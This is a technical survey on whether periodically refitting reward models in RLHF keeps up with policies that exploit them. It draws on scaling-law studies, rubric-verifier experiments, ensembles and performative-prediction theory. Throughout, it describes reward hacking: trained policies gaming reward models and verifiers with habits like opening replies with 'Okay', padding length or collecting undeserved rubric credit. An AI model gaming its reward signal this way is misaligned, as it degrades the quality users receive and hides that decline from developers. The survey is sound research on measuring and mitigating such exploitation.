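# Whether periodically refitted reward models keep pace with the policies that exploit them

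## What refitting a reward model involves, and what keeping pace means

Reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) trains a language model on people's judgements of its answers. People cannot judge every answer that a training run produces, so developers collect a limited number of judgements and fit a second model, the reward model, to predict them. They then train the language model, called the policy, to give answers that the reward model predicts people will judge favourably.

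A reward model only approximates human judgements, and training tends to lead the policy towards outputs where the approximation is wrong. One remedy is to refit the reward model, which means collecting new judgements of the policy's current outputs and training the reward model again. Developers who refit periodically hope that the reward model will stay accurate as the policy changes, but it is not obvious that it does.

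Baldo, Farinhas and colleagues (2026) give a simple example of the difficulty in *Mitigating Reward Hacking in Preference Reward Models with Evolving Penalties*. They trained a policy to write a counsellor's next reply to a patient, using a reward model that predicted which replies a clinical psychologist would prefer. Over 200 training steps, the policy's reward kept rising, and the share of its replies that opened with the word "Okay" went from almost none to about 60%. One such reply is harmless, but a counsellor who opens most replies this way sounds like a machine. The policy's score on a separate benchmark of counselling quality peaked at 3.69 and finished at 3.37. A second policy, which wrote short stories, ended up putting the word "galactic" into almost all of them, whatever the prompt.

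An exploit is a feature of a response that raises the reward model's score without raising quality. Most exploits are mundane. The survey *Reward Hacking in the Era of Large Models* (2026) puts writing style first, especially response length. *Reinforcement Learning from User Feedback* (2025) describes a chat model trained to win "love" reactions from users. The most heavily optimised version said "bye" in 2.8% of its messages, up from 0.72% before this training. Users generally left "love" reactions as they ended a conversation, so the reward model had come to associate farewells with them.

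### From preference labels to scores

A preference label records which of two responses to the same prompt a rater thinks better. Christiano, Leike and colleagues (2017) made such labels practical for large neural networks in *Deep Reinforcement Learning from Human Preferences*. Their raters compared one- to two-second clips of simulated robots and Atari games rather than text. The researchers asked for comparisons because people were more consistent when comparing clips than when giving absolute scores.

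The reward model has to turn these either-or judgements into a number for each response. The usual link is the Bradley-Terry model, a formula from 1952 for ranking items by paired comparison. If r(A) and r(B) are the scores of two responses, the probability that a rater prefers A is

P(A preferred to B) = 1 / (1 + e^(r(B) − r(A)))

If A scores 2.0 and B scores 1.0, the formula gives a 73% chance that the rater picks A. A difference of 2 gives 88%, and equal scores give 50%. Christiano and colleagues compare this to Elo ratings in chess, where the difference between two players' ratings predicts how often one beats the other.

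A reward model's predictions depend only on the differences between its scores. Adding 5 to every score leaves every prediction unchanged, so the scores of two reward models, or of one model before and after a refit, have no common zero. Comparing them requires first putting them on one scale.

*A Survey of Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Kaufmann, Weng and colleagues, 2023) describes fitting by maximum likelihood, which adjusts the reward model to make the raters' labels as probable as possible. Each label contributes a loss of −ln P, and training minimizes the total. If the rater in the example picks A, the loss is 0.31. If the rater picks B, it is 1.31, and training moves the two scores towards each other.

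The same arithmetic shows how a reward model can come to favor a particular word. Suppose that in each of 100 made-up pairs, one reply opens with "Okay" and the other does not. Raters prefer the "Okay" reply in 60 pairs because those replies also acknowledge what the patient just said. If the reward model rewards the word but not the acknowledgement, the best-fitting bonus for the word is ln(60/40), or about 0.4. The word can get this bonus even though every label is correct, because many different reward models can fit the same correct labels. *Open Problems and Fundamental Limitations of Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Casper, Davies and colleagues, 2023) counts this among the basic difficulties of the method.

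### Optimising the policy, and the KL penalty

In the counselling run, the policy wrote 16 replies to each prompt, and the reward model scored them. The training algorithm then made replies that scored above the group's mean more likely and those below it less likely.

If four replies are equally good, but one opens with "Okay" and scores 1.4 while the others score 1.0, the mean is 1.1. The "Okay" reply is 0.3 above the mean and the others are 0.1 below it, so the update makes "Okay" more likely. This pressure lasts until every reply opens with the word. The mean then includes the full bonus, so the update no longer encourages the habit, but it doesn't discourage it either.

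The common brake is a KL penalty. KL divergence measures how far the policy's distribution of responses has moved from its starting point. It is the average, over the responses the policy now writes, of the logarithm of their probability now divided by their probability at the start, and its unit is the nat. If "Okay" opened 1% of replies at the start and opens 60% now, the opening word alone accounts for

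0.6 × ln(0.60/0.01) + 0.4 × ln(0.40/0.99) ≈ 2.1 nats

The penalty subtracts a share of that logarithm from the reward for each response:

reward = r(x, y) − β × ln[π(y|x) / π₀(y|x)]

where x is the prompt, y the response, π the current policy, π₀ the policy at the start, and β a weight that the developer sets. With β at 0.1, an "Okay" reply at this stage pays 0.1 × ln 60, or 0.41, slightly more than its bonus of 0.4. If nothing else distinguished the replies, the habit would settle at about 36% of them instead of spreading to all. The penalty thus limits an exploit without removing it, and it resists a real improvement just as strongly. Experimenters often keep it very weak. Wolf, Kirk and Musolesi (2025), in *Reward Model Overoptimisation in Iterated RLHF*, used a β of 0.0001, at which the "Okay" reply would pay almost nothing.

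### Over-optimisation and the gold reward model

Over-optimisation is the stage of training at which the reward model's score still rises while true quality falls. Lambert's *Over Optimization*, a chapter of a textbook on RLHF, distinguishes it from overfitting. An overfitted model does well on its training examples but badly on new ones, by the same measure. An over-optimised policy can score well even on new prompts if the reward model is the judge, because the reward model is itself the flawed measure. Detecting over-optimisation therefore requires a second, independent measure of quality, not just held-out prompts.

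Human raters could measure true quality throughout a training run, but this would be expensive because it takes many labels. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization* (Gao, Schulman and Hilton, 2022) replaced the raters with a gold reward model, a 6-billion-parameter model whose scores were defined as true quality. The gold model labelled pairs of responses, and smaller reward models, with 3 million to 3 billion parameters, learned from those labels. The policy trained against one of the smaller models, and its gold score could be checked at any point. The paper treated the gap between the two scores as a sign of how far the policy was exploiting the smaller model.

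Human raters sometimes prefer an answer that only looks right. A gold reward model's scores are correct by definition, so experiments that use one in place of human raters cannot show a policy exploiting the raters' mistakes. Gao and colleagues acknowledge this limitation.

Gao and colleagues also used the gold score to test the effect of the KL penalty. In their runs, the gold score depended only on how far the policy had moved from its starting point, whatever the penalty, so the penalty had the same effect as stopping earlier. Lambert writes that a higher penalty reduces over-optimisation at a given KL distance. These runs do not support that claim, though Gao and colleagues warn that their result may be sensitive to training settings. If they are right, a penalty can keep a policy away from the region where its reward model fails, but it does not shrink that region, as refitting is meant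 to.

### The refit loop

Wolf and colleagues write the loop out as an algorithm. One round runs as follows:

1. The current policy writes two responses to each prompt in a set.
2. A rater, or a gold reward model in a simulation, labels the better of the two.
3. The developer combines the new labels with all, some or none of the labels from earlier rounds.
4. The developer trains a reward model on the combined set.
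5. The developer picks a starting point for the policy and optimises it against the new reward model.
6. The resulting policy writes the responses for the next round.

In their experiments each round used 1,000 prompts for labelling and 6,000 steps of policy training, and they ran four rounds.

Developers choose how often to refit the reward model. On a fixed schedule, they collect labels once, fit the model once and never refit it. Christiano and colleagues tried this as a comparison, using only labels from the beginning of training, and it did poorly. In Pong, the agent sometimes learned to avoid losing points but not to score, and it repeated the same long volley.

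On a periodic schedule, developers refit the reward model after each large batch of labels, then optimise the policy for a long stretch before collecting more labels. Casper and colleagues describe this step-by-step order as the usual practice with language models.

On an online schedule, the reward model changes with every batch of labels while the policy is still training. The main method of Christiano and colleagues worked this way. Policy training, human comparison and reward-model fitting ran side by side, each passing its results to the next. Labels came in quickly at first and then more slowly, at about half the rate once training had run twice as long. An online schedule has a cost of its own, which Kaufmann and colleagues point out: the policy is learning from a reward that changes while it learns, and the training algorithm has to cope with that. (Usage varies. Gao and colleagues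 call a set-up "online" when fresh labels periodically train a new reward model, which is a periodic schedule in the sense used here.)

The refit interval is the amount of policy training, or the number of labels, between two refits. According to Casper and colleagues, refitting too often wastes some of the information in the labels, but refitting too rarely lets the policy move into regions where the reward model is unreliable. A limited budget makes this trade-off harder, because splitting the budget evenly across ten rounds leaves each round with a tenth of the labels.

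In each round, developers must also decide which old labels to keep. Using only the newest labels takes little compute and reflects the current policy. Keeping all of them gives the reward model more to learn from, but fitting takes more compute with every round. Wolf and colleagues also tried sampling labels from all rounds while holding the total constant. Developers can carry over old reward models too, for instance by averaging their scores or taking the lowest.

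The other decision is whether the policy restarts from its original state or continues from the end of the last round. Restarting discards both the exploits and the gains of the previous round, and the developer has to repeat the optimisation. Continuing keeps both, and the policy moves further from its original state over the rounds. Wolf and colleagues also tested an intermediate option, which starts each round from a weighted average of the policy's parameters before and after the previous round.

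Whether the policy restarts affects whether to keep the old labels. A policy that restarts will at first write the kind of response it wrote in round 1. A reward model fitted only to the newest labels has had little training on such responses, which is a reason to keep the old labels whenever the policy restarts.

### Why new labels should help, and why they may not be enough

A reward model learns from responses that the policy wrote before optimisation began. Optimisation then changes the policy, and the reward model has to score responses unlike any in its training data. Patterns in that data may not hold for the new responses. For example, users did send love reactions at the end of conversations, but that is little evidence that they would react the same way to a farewell in the middle of one. Refitting the reward model on labels of the policy's current responses trains it on the kind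 of text it has to score.

The spread of an exploit can increase the number of labels that provide evidence about it. A label gives direct evidence about the word "Okay" only if exactly one response in the pair opens with it. If 1% of replies open that way, about 20 in 1,000 random pairs meet this condition. If 60% do, 480 in 1,000 pairs meet it.

But the number of pairs that differ falls again as the exploit spreads. When 99% of responses use the word, only 20 pairs in 1,000 differ, as at the start, and at 100% none do. New labels then give no information about the word, and only older ones can correct its score. Casper and colleagues warn more generally that features the reward model overrates become more common in the labelled data, and that its errors become hard to correct once the policy stops producing alternatives. This is a reason to refit before a habit takes over, and to keep some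 labels from before it did.

Pairwise labels also can't capture a habit that is visible only across many replies. A rater who compares two replies to one patient cannot see that most of the policy's other replies open with "Okay", and may well have no preference about the opening. Refitting on such labels would reduce the bonus for "Okay" from 0.4 to about zero, but would not turn it into a penalty. A policy that restarted would lose the habit, but one that continued from the previous round would have little reason to drop it.

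The larger concern is that the new reward model has errors too, though different ones, and the next round of optimisation favours whatever that model scores too highly. When Baldo and colleagues retrained their reward model on examples of the exploits they had found, the policy over-optimised again, mostly through new exploits. Wolf and colleagues pose the open question of whether repeated refitting solves over-optimisation, only postpones it, or brings it back each round in another form.

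### Three tests of keeping pace

Evidence on these outcomes is hard to compare because a reward model can keep pace in one sense but not another. Three tests distinguish these senses.

- The round-to-round test: true quality at the end of a round is no lower than at the end of the round before.
- The gap test: the gap between the reward model's score and true quality, measured at the end of each round, does not widen from one round to the next.
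- The within-round test: true quality does not decline at any point while the policy is training against one reward model.

The within-round test checks whether any over-optimisation happens between two refits, while the round-to-round test checks only whether each refit leaves the developer at least as well off as before.

The following made-up figures show a system that passes one and fails the other. The policy restarts at a quality of 50 each round, and quality and score are on the same scale.

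| Round | Highest quality during the round | Quality at the end | Score at the end | Gap at the end |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 60 | 54 | 66 | 12 |
| 2 | 64 | 58 | 69 | 11 |
| 3 | 67 | 61 | 71 | 10 |
| 4 | 69 | 63 | 72 | 9 |

Quality at the end of each round rises from 54 to 63 and the gap narrows from 12 to 9, so the system passes both the round-to-round test and the gap test. It fails the within-round test in all four rounds, because quality peaks partway through each round and then falls six points by the end. A developer who measures quality only at the end of each round sees steady progress and misses that the policy from the middle of round 2, at 64, was better than the one from the end of round 4.

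If the policy carries over between rounds, each round begins at the quality where the last one ended, so a system that passes the within-round test every time must also pass the round-to-round test. If the policy restarts each round, it can pass the first test and fail the second. For example, quality could rise throughout round 3 but end lower than it did in round 2 because the newer reward model guided training less well.

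A policy that doesn't change can also pass all three tests easily. A KL penalty strong enough to hold the policy at its starting point would prevent any decline or widening gap, but also any improvement. A fair comparison therefore uses rounds in which the policy has moved about equally far. KL divergence can measure that distance as long as the optimisation method stays the same, because Gao and colleagues found that different methods use very different amounts of KL for the same gain.

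The within-round test is the hardest to apply outside a simulation. An experimenter with a gold reward model can easily check quality every few hundred steps, but checks by human raters each require new labels of the policy's current outputs. Without those labels, over-optimisation is difficult to detect while it is happening, as Casper and colleagues note.

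## Experiments with a reward model that is never refitted

Without refitting, a training run is one long round, so only the within-round test applies. Policies usually fail that test because they over-optimise. Refitting has to improve on this result and on what a developer could get by starting with a larger reward model, more labels or several reward models at once.

### The curve for a single reward model

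Gao and colleagues began with GPT-3 models trained to imitate human-written answers. They used the gold reward model to label 100,000 pairs of answers, always marking the higher-scoring answer as preferred. They held back 10,000 of these pairs for testing and fitted the smaller reward models on up to 90,000.

They optimised against each reward model in two ways. One was reinforcement learning, in most runs without a KL penalty. The other was best-of-n sampling, which leaves the policy's parameters alone: the policy writes n answers to a prompt, and the reward model picks the one it scores highest. A larger n means stronger optimisation, and the KL divergence follows directly from n:

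KL = ln n − (n − 1)/n

Picking the best of 1,000 answers corresponds to about 5.9 nats, and the best of 60,000 to about 10.

One prompt was the riddle "What is full of holes but still holds water?" A small reward model scored "A sponge" highest among 10 answers and an answer about a tornado highest among 100. The reward model's score for the top answer rose from 0.23 to 0.90, while the gold score fell from 0.48 to −0.34. Results for single prompts are erratic (the top answer among 30,000 was about a pothole and had a gold score of 0.55), but the average over many prompts follows a smooth curve.

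Gao and colleagues fitted one formula to each method. With d as the square root of the KL divergence and R as the gold score, measured from the starting policy's average, they are:

- best-of-n sampling: R = d(a − b d)
- reinforcement learning: R = d(a − b ln d)

The constants a and b differ between methods and reward models. Roughly, a measures how much the policy gains as it moves away from its starting point, and b measures how quickly those gains shrink.

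For reinforcement learning with a = 1 and b = 0.3, the slope of the curve is a − b − b ln d. The slope reaches zero when ln d = 0.7/0.3, so the curve peaks at d ≈ 10.3.

| d | KL divergence (nats) | Gold score |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 1.0 |
| 5 | 25 | 2.6 |
| 10.3 | 106 | 3.1 |
| 20 | 400 | 2.0 |
| 28 | 784 | 0.0 |
| 30 | 900 | −0.6 |

At a d of about 28 the policy has lost everything it gained, and beyond that it is worse than when it started.

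Random error in the reward model's scores would not produce such a fall. Suppose each score is the gold score plus independent noise, and both are normally distributed with equal variance. On average, the gold score then rises half as much as the reward model's score, but it does not fall. Gao and colleagues therefore attribute the fall, and the b term, mainly to errors on responses unlike those in the reward model's training data, which are the errors refitting is meant to correct.

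The reinforcement-learning formula fits badly near d = 0 because its slope becomes infinite there, and no real policy improves infinitely fast at its first step. Replacing ln d with ln(1 + d) gives a finite slope, but the researchers found that this version extrapolated substantially worse. The infinite slope hardly affects a single long run, but it matters more when someone extends the curve to many short rounds, each starting near zero. Neither formula describes the reward model's own score well.

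Gao and colleagues chose the best-of-n formula using values of n up to 1,000, then checked it successfully at 60,000. The logarithm in the other formula is less certain. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms* (2024) applied that formula to methods that train a policy on preference labels without a separate reward model, with GPT-4 as the judge of quality. The formula fitted well, but a simple quadratic in d did about equally well, so the rise and fall is better established than the exact shape of the curve.

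At least the first part of the pattern also appears with labels from real people. Lambert describes an experiment by Bai and colleagues (2022), who split a set of preference labels in half, fitted a reward model to each half and trained a policy against the first model. After about 150,000 training samples, further gains on the first model no longer carried over to the second. Both models started from the same pretraining data, so they may share errors, and the comparison could understate the problem.

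### Larger reward models and more labels

Gao and colleagues varied the size of the reward model while holding the policy and the 90,000 labels constant. In the reinforcement-learning runs, a barely changed, but b fell smoothly as the reward model grew. In the example above, lowering b only slightly, from 0.3 to 0.25, moves the peak from a d of 10.3 to about 20 and raises the gold score there from 3.1 to 5.0. On this formula, a larger reward model postpones the decline, but the gold score still peaks and then falls as long as b is above zero.

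More labels also helped, but only above about 2,000. With fewer, reward models of every size did little better than chance. Training four times on the same 2,000 labels did not improve the gold score, whereas training on 8,000 different labels improved it substantially. The threshold probably depends on the models and the task, but splitting a small labelling budget over many rounds and fitting a new reward model from scratch in each could leave every model with too few labels.

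Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026), in *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization*, measured how much additional labels help with newer models. Their gold reward model had 70 billion parameters, and the reward models fitted to its labels had 0.6 to 4 billion. They varied the number of labels from 600 to 300,000 and recorded the highest gold score that best-of-n sampling reached with each reward model. This peak grew roughly with the square root of the logarithm of the number of labels. Ignoring the fitted constants, going from 600 to 300,000 labels would raise the peak by about 40%, and doubling the 300,000 would add less than 3%.

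A set of M pairs contains at most 2M different responses, so the labels can at most identify the best of those. If response quality follows a normal distribution, the best of 10 random draws lies on average 1.5 standard deviations above the mean, the best of 100 lies 2.5 above, and the best of 1,000 lies 3.2 above. Each tenfold increase adds less than the last. Aouad and colleagues conclude that the KL divergence a developer can safely allow grows only with the logarithm of the number of labels.

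The proof by Aouad and colleagues assumes that whoever chooses the pairs knows nothing about the quality of the responses. Refitting breaks this assumption because earlier labels have already improved the policy that generates the new pairs. The limit therefore applies to collecting more labels at the start, but it may not apply to collecting the same number over several rounds. Aouad and colleagues leave multi-round collection and actual policy training to future work.

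Using a larger policy changed surprisingly little in Gao and colleagues' experiments. Their policy of 6 billion parameters started out better than their policy of 1.2 billion and gained less, but its gold score peaked at almost the same KL divergence. They tested only these two sizes. *Scaling Laws for Generative Reward Models* (2026) covers policies from 0.6 to 8 billion parameters trained against a fixed judge of 4 billion, and also shows early gains followed by late reversals. Each of its curves comes from a single run. Reporting only the best checkpoint of each run, as is common, hides these reversals.

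### Rubrics in place of a learned score

Many developers now score open-ended answers with rubrics. A rubric is a list of criteria for one prompt, such as the facts a good medical answer should mention. A language model, called the verifier, marks each criterion as met or not met, and the reward is the weighted share of criteria met. In these experiments the verifier serves as a fixed reward model, although nobody fits it to preference labels.

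Mahmoud, Rezaei and colleagues (2026), in *Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning*, trained a 7-billion-parameter policy on medical and science questions. They compared a weak verifier, GPT-4o-mini, with a stronger one, GPT-OSS-120B, and used three frontier models from different companies as a reference panel. Every 25 training steps, they calculated the share of criteria newly marked as met by the verifier that all three panel members rejected.

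| Verifier | Subject | Newly credited criteria that the panel rejected |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o-mini | Medical | rose from 39% to 65% |
| GPT-4o-mini | Science | rose from 63% to 75% |
| GPT-OSS-120B | Medical | stayed between 15% and 21% |
| GPT-OSS-120B | Science | stayed between 19% and 28% |

By the end of the medical run with the weak verifier, the panel judged that about two thirds of the credit the policy was newly earning was undeserved. For example, the verifier might accept an answer that met only half of a two-part criterion or merely touched on the right topic. The mix of such mistakes hardly changed during training. The share of undeserved credit rose in the same way for policies with 14 and 32 billion parameters.

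The researchers also tested the medical policies on HealthBench, a separate benchmark with rubrics written by physicians. The policy trained with the weak verifier peaked at step 200 and had lost a quarter of its gain by step 450. The one trained with the stronger verifier was still improving when the run ended.

That is weak evidence of a remedy, because HealthBench is itself a set of rubrics. When the panel compared answers without a rubric, it preferred the untrained policy to the one trained with the stronger verifier on 78% of medical prompts, but with the rubric it preferred the trained policy on 86%. Training made the answers more complete, but also less accurate, less relevant and much longer. About 90% of the weight in the rubrics rewarded an answer for including something, and less than 9% penalised errors or unwanted content. A stronger verifier applies the rubric more faithfully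 but cannot penalise faults that the rubric leaves out.

Mahmoud and colleagues ran each configuration only once, and the models on their panel may share blind spots with the verifiers. But other work supports the basic pattern. *Rubric Dropout* (2026) finds that quality under rubric rewards rises and then decays on tasks outside the training distribution, much as Gao and colleagues found for learned reward models. In *Reproducing, Analyzing, and Detecting Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning* (2026), Wang, Hao and colleagues planted known biases in a judge, which let them reproduce the exploitation reliably and identify when it began.

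### Ensembles of fixed reward models

An ensemble combines the scores of several reward models. If one model overrates a bad answer and the others do not, combining the scores conservatively, for example by taking the lowest, removes the error.

*Reward Model Ensembles Help Mitigate Overoptimization* (2023) measured results with a gold reward model. Under best-of-n sampling, the gold score did not decline when the rule for combining the ensemble's scores penalised disagreement. With a plain average, it still declined when a quarter of the labels were wrong. With reinforcement learning, the rules that penalised disagreement reduced the decline, but eliminated it only when combined with a small KL penalty. Running several complete reward models takes a lot of compute, but *Scalable Ensembling For Mitigating Reward Overoptimisation* (2024) got similar gold scores from one reward model with three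 separate output layers.

Eisenstein, Nagpal and colleagues (2023), in *Helping or Herding?*, reached a less hopeful conclusion using human labels. They pretrained a language model five times from different random starting points and fitted each copy to the labels five times, which gave 25 reward models per task. Ensembles drawn from different pretraining runs did better than ensembles drawn from a single run. With the largest reward models, the summary chosen from 64 candidates beat the original policy's summaries 90% of the time when an ensemble from different runs chose it, 87% when an ensemble from one run did and 85% when a single reward model did.

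Reinforcement learning moved the policy much further, and quality then fell in many of the runs, though least often with the diverse ensembles. Evaluations by a separate language model, which had not seen the preference labels, showed more decline than those by the researchers' own evaluation model.

Every member of the ensemble rewarded the remaining exploits. In the chat task, lists made up about 8% of both the preferred and the rejected responses in the labelled data, but about half of the policy's responses after training against the ensemble. Summaries doubled in length. Neither averaging the members' scores nor taking the lowest can correct an error that all the members make. New labels might correct it, since about half of the policy's responses are now lists.

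Larger reward models, more labels and ensembles mostly postpone the decline. In some runs, such as those with the cautious ensembles and the stronger verifier, researchers saw no decline within the range they tested, but this doesn't show that longer training would have been safe.

### Why held-out accuracy is a poor guide

Developers usually check a reward model on preference pairs kept out of its training data. Its accuracy is the share of these pairs in which it scores the preferred response higher. A more accurate reward model won't necessarily last longer before a policy exploits it, because accuracy can miss exactly the errors that the policy comes to exploit during optimisation.

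Suppose a reward model gives a large, undeserved bonus to a phrase that appears in 1% of the starting policy's responses. In only about 2% of random pairs does one response contain the phrase and the other not. If the model is right on 50% of these pairs and 70% of the rest, its overall accuracy is 69.6% instead of 70%, a drop hardly anyone would notice. Yet there is a 63% chance that at least one of 100 responses to a prompt contains the phrase, and best-of-100 sampling will pick such a response if the bonus is large enough. Reinforcement learning can then make the phrase common. *Real-Time Aligned Reward Model beyond Semantics* (2026) describes a real case in which a reward model had learned to score apologies highly.

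Reward models can be almost equally accurate and still disagree about which response is best. Among the 25 reward models of Eisenstein and colleagues, those of the same size had nearly the same accuracy on each of the two preference tasks, with a standard deviation of less than one percentage point. But when two of these same-size models came from different pretraining runs, they picked different responses as the best of 16 more than half the time.

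Accuracy also doesn't measure how far apart two scores are. A reward model that scores three responses 3, 2 and 1 is exactly as accurate as one that scores them 1.002, 1.001 and 1.000, but the second gives the policy far less to learn from. *What Makes a Reward Model a Good Teacher?* (2025) proves that even a perfectly accurate reward model can make training arbitrarily slow for this reason. Some ranking errors also do no harm. *When Errors Can Be Beneficial* (2026) weights errors by the damage they do during training, and the weighted measure usually predicts results better than plain accuracy, though sometimes still weakly.

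Among reasonably good reward models, accuracy is a poor predictor of how well policies perform after training. In one group of eight reward models in *RewardBench 2* (2025), accuracy ranged from 55.5% to 68.5%, but the trained policies all scored between 59.5 and 60.7, and the least accurate reward model produced the best policy. *The Accuracy Paradox in RLHF* (2024) likewise got its best policies from moderately accurate reward models. *R-Align* (2026) found a correlation of only 0.37 between accuracy and later performance on one benchmark, but its reward models were all between 73% and 76% accurate, and such a narrow range tends to weaken any correlation.

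These studies mostly measure how good the policy is at the end of training, which depends on both how fast it learned and how soon it began to exploit the reward model. There is less direct evidence on when exploitation begins. *Rethinking Reward Model Evaluation* (2024) concludes that accuracy alone may not fully reflect over-optimisation. Gao and colleagues, however, found weak evidence that reward models with equal loss on held-out pairs are equally robust to optimisation. Their reward models ranged from barely better than chance to fairly good, and across a range that wide, a better-fitting model is probably harder to exploit. But when a refit changes accuracy by only a point or two, the new reward model could be much harder to exploit than the old one, or no harder at all.

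## Mathematical models of repeated refitting

A policy trained against a fixed reward model improves for a while and then gets worse. How much refitting can change this depends on what each refit restores, which researchers have modelled in very different ways. Every refit brings a further gain under one set of assumptions, but refitting may never converge under another.

### Splitting one run into several

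Gao and colleagues did not experiment with refitting, but they worked out what their curve for reinforcement learning would imply for it. Suppose a developer splits a run of length d into k equal stretches and refits the reward model before each one. If the curve starts afresh each time, a stretch of length d/k adds (d/k)(a − b ln(d/k)) to the gold score. All k stretches together give

R = d(a − b ln d + b ln k)

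The refits therefore raise the final gold score by b d ln k over that of an unbroken run. With the earlier values of a = 1 and b = 0.3, an unbroken run to d = 20 ends with a gold score of 2.0, while a run split into four stretches of d = 5 ends at 10.3.

Refitting also moves the peak. In an unbroken run, the gold score peaks at 3.1, at a d of about 10.3. With four stretches, each can go that far before the score falls, so the peak moves to a d of about 41 and a gold score of 12.4. Any curve with a peak, logarithmic or not, would shift in the same proportion, because the calculation repeats the first stretch k times. The calculation assumes that every refit works as well as the first fit, so the shift is not evidence that refits do.

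Gao and colleagues assume that a and b stay the same in every round and that distances add up across rounds. They base the second assumption on their observation that KL divergence grew roughly with the square of the number of training steps. The calculation also needs error-free labels, which a gold reward model provides but human raters do not. Even with such labels, refitting leaves a unchanged, so it does not recover what the policy loses to random noise in the scores.

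Both constants are likely to change between rounds. A policy that has already improved has less left to gain, which should lower a. Because b depends partly on the number of labels, keeping it constant would require about as many labels for each refit as for the first fit. Even then, b could rise if the newer responses are harder to judge. In the made-up figures below, a stays at 1 and b rises by 0.05 each round.

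| Round | b | Distance to the peak | Gain at the peak | Gain after a distance of 10.3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.30 | 10.3 | 3.1 | 3.1 |
| 2 | 0.35 | 6.4 | 2.2 | 1.9 |
| 3 | 0.40 | 4.5 | 1.8 | 0.7 |
| 4 | 0.45 | 3.4 | 1.5 | −0.5 |

A developer who stopped each round at its peak would gain 8.7 in total instead of 12.4. One who used the first round's distance in every round would gain 5.2, fail the within-round test from round 2 onwards, and fail the round-to-round test in round 4.

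Distances add up only if the policy keeps moving in the same direction. A policy that drops an exploit after a refit moves part of the way back towards its starting point. The assumption that distances add up is therefore least accurate when refitting succeeds in making the policy drop exploits.

The formula's most obvious fault is that it sets no limit on the gain from refitting. At a fixed d of 10.3, the gold score is 3.1 with one stretch, 7.4 with four, 17.3 with 100 and 24.5 with 1,000. This happens because the curve's slope is infinite at d = 0, and shorter stretches put more of the run on the unrealistically steep part near that point. If ln(1 + d) replaces ln d, the score at this distance cannot exceed 10.3, however often the developer refits.

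Gao and colleagues say the result can hold only up to some maximum k, because they expect the curve to break down below some minimum distance. They leave that minimum for later research to find. Evidence from longer runs does not help much to locate it, because a curve can fit a whole run well but fit its first few steps badly.

### Whether repeated retraining settles down

Gao and colleagues assume that each refit succeeds. In *Performative Prediction*, Perdomo, Zrnic and colleagues (2020) ask the more basic question of whether a sequence of refits converges at all. They study predictions that change what they predict. For example, a bank that expects a customer to default charges a higher interest rate, which makes default more likely. When the bank retrains on the resulting data, its new predictions change the data again.

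The refit loop has the same structure. Let θ stand for the reward model's parameters and D(θ) for the labelled pairs that result when a policy trains against that reward model. Retraining picks the parameters with the lowest average loss on the data that the previous parameters produced:

θ(next) = the θ that minimises the average loss on D(θ(current))

Perdomo and colleagues prove that this process converges to a single stable point if

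ε < γ / L

The three constants are:

- ε, the sensitivity of the data. If the parameters change by one unit, the distribution of the data moves by at most ε. The measure is the earth mover's distance, which is the average distance that data points have to move to turn one distribution into the other.
- γ, the strong convexity of the loss. It is the least amount by which the loss curves upwards. A high γ means that the data pin down the best parameters firmly.
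- L, the smoothness of the loss. It is the most that the slope of the loss can change when the parameters or a data point move by one unit. (Perdomo and colleagues write β for this constant, which here already stands for the weight of the KL penalty.)

Each refit multiplies the distance to the stable point by at most εL/γ. If that factor is below 1, the distance shrinks towards zero.

Perdomo and colleagues illustrate the limit with a model that predicts a single number θ. The outcome that follows is 1 + εθ, and the loss is the squared error. For this loss γ and L are equal, so the condition is simply ε < 1. Each retraining sets the prediction to the last outcome observed. Starting from zero, the predictions run as follows:

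| Retraining | Prediction with ε = 0.5 | Prediction with ε = 1.5 |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1.00 | 1.0 |
| 2 | 1.50 | 2.5 |
| 3 | 1.75 | 4.8 |
| 4 | 1.88 | 8.1 |
| 5 | 1.94 | 13.2 |

With ε at 0.5, the predictions approach 2, where the prediction equals the outcome. With ε at 1.5, each correction changes the outcome by more than the correction itself, so the error grows. A stable point still exists at −2, but retraining moves the predictions away from it unless they start there.

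If any one of the condition's three requirements is dropped, retraining in some cases never converges. *Dissecting Performative Prediction* (2026), a survey, still gives the theorem in this form. *Stochastic Optimization for Performative Prediction* (2020) proves that retraining by single gradient steps, which is closer to an online schedule, can also fail to converge once ε reaches γ/L, whatever the step sizes.

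Systems outside the proven range can still converge. Perdomo and colleagues simulated a bank that scored 18,357 loan applicants, who could change three of their ten recorded features in response to the scoring rule. Gradient retraining converged when the applicants responded weakly, even though none of the values of ε they tried met the condition they had proved for that method. It diverged when the applicants responded strongly.

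### Why a stable point need not be a good one

At a stable point, retraining returns the same reward model. This can happen because the model is right, or because the new data contain nothing that would correct it. For example, if a reward model gives a bonus to replies that open with "Okay", and the policy now opens every reply that way, new labels contain no evidence against the bonus. If the developer continues training the reward model on those labels alone, the bonus and the policy's behavior both persist, so the loop is stable.

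Perdomo and colleagues show that stable points lie close to the best achievable model when the data respond only weakly. *Outside the Echo Chamber* (2021) shows that when the data respond more strongly, the only stable point can be the worst model available, and arbitrarily worse than the best. This can happen once ε exceeds half of γ/L, at which point retraining is still certain to converge.

"Best" in this theory also means the lowest prediction error. A reward model could perfectly predict raters' choices between two equally poor answers. Convergence is therefore somewhat relevant to the gap test, but it does not guarantee that the policy's answers improve.

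### How well reward models meet the condition

Reward models fit the theorem's assumptions poorly. Adding the same constant to every score leaves the Bradley-Terry loss unchanged, so the loss is flat in at least one direction and γ is zero. A developer can restore some curvature by penalising large parameters, as Perdomo and colleagues did in their simulation, but a large neural network's loss is still not convex.

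The theorem also requires that the same parameters always produce the same data. This roughly holds if the policy restarts from its original state each round, but not if it continues from the previous round, because its responses then depend on every reward model it has trained against.

The limit on sensitivity may be the hardest requirement to meet. A policy that simply picks the highest-scoring response can switch answers when scores change slightly, so a tiny refit can replace all of the data. The KL penalty makes the switch more gradual. If training reaches the best trade-off between reward and penalty, the odds of a habit are its starting odds multiplied by e^(bonus/β), where the bonus is the extra reward the habit earns and β is the weight of the penalty.

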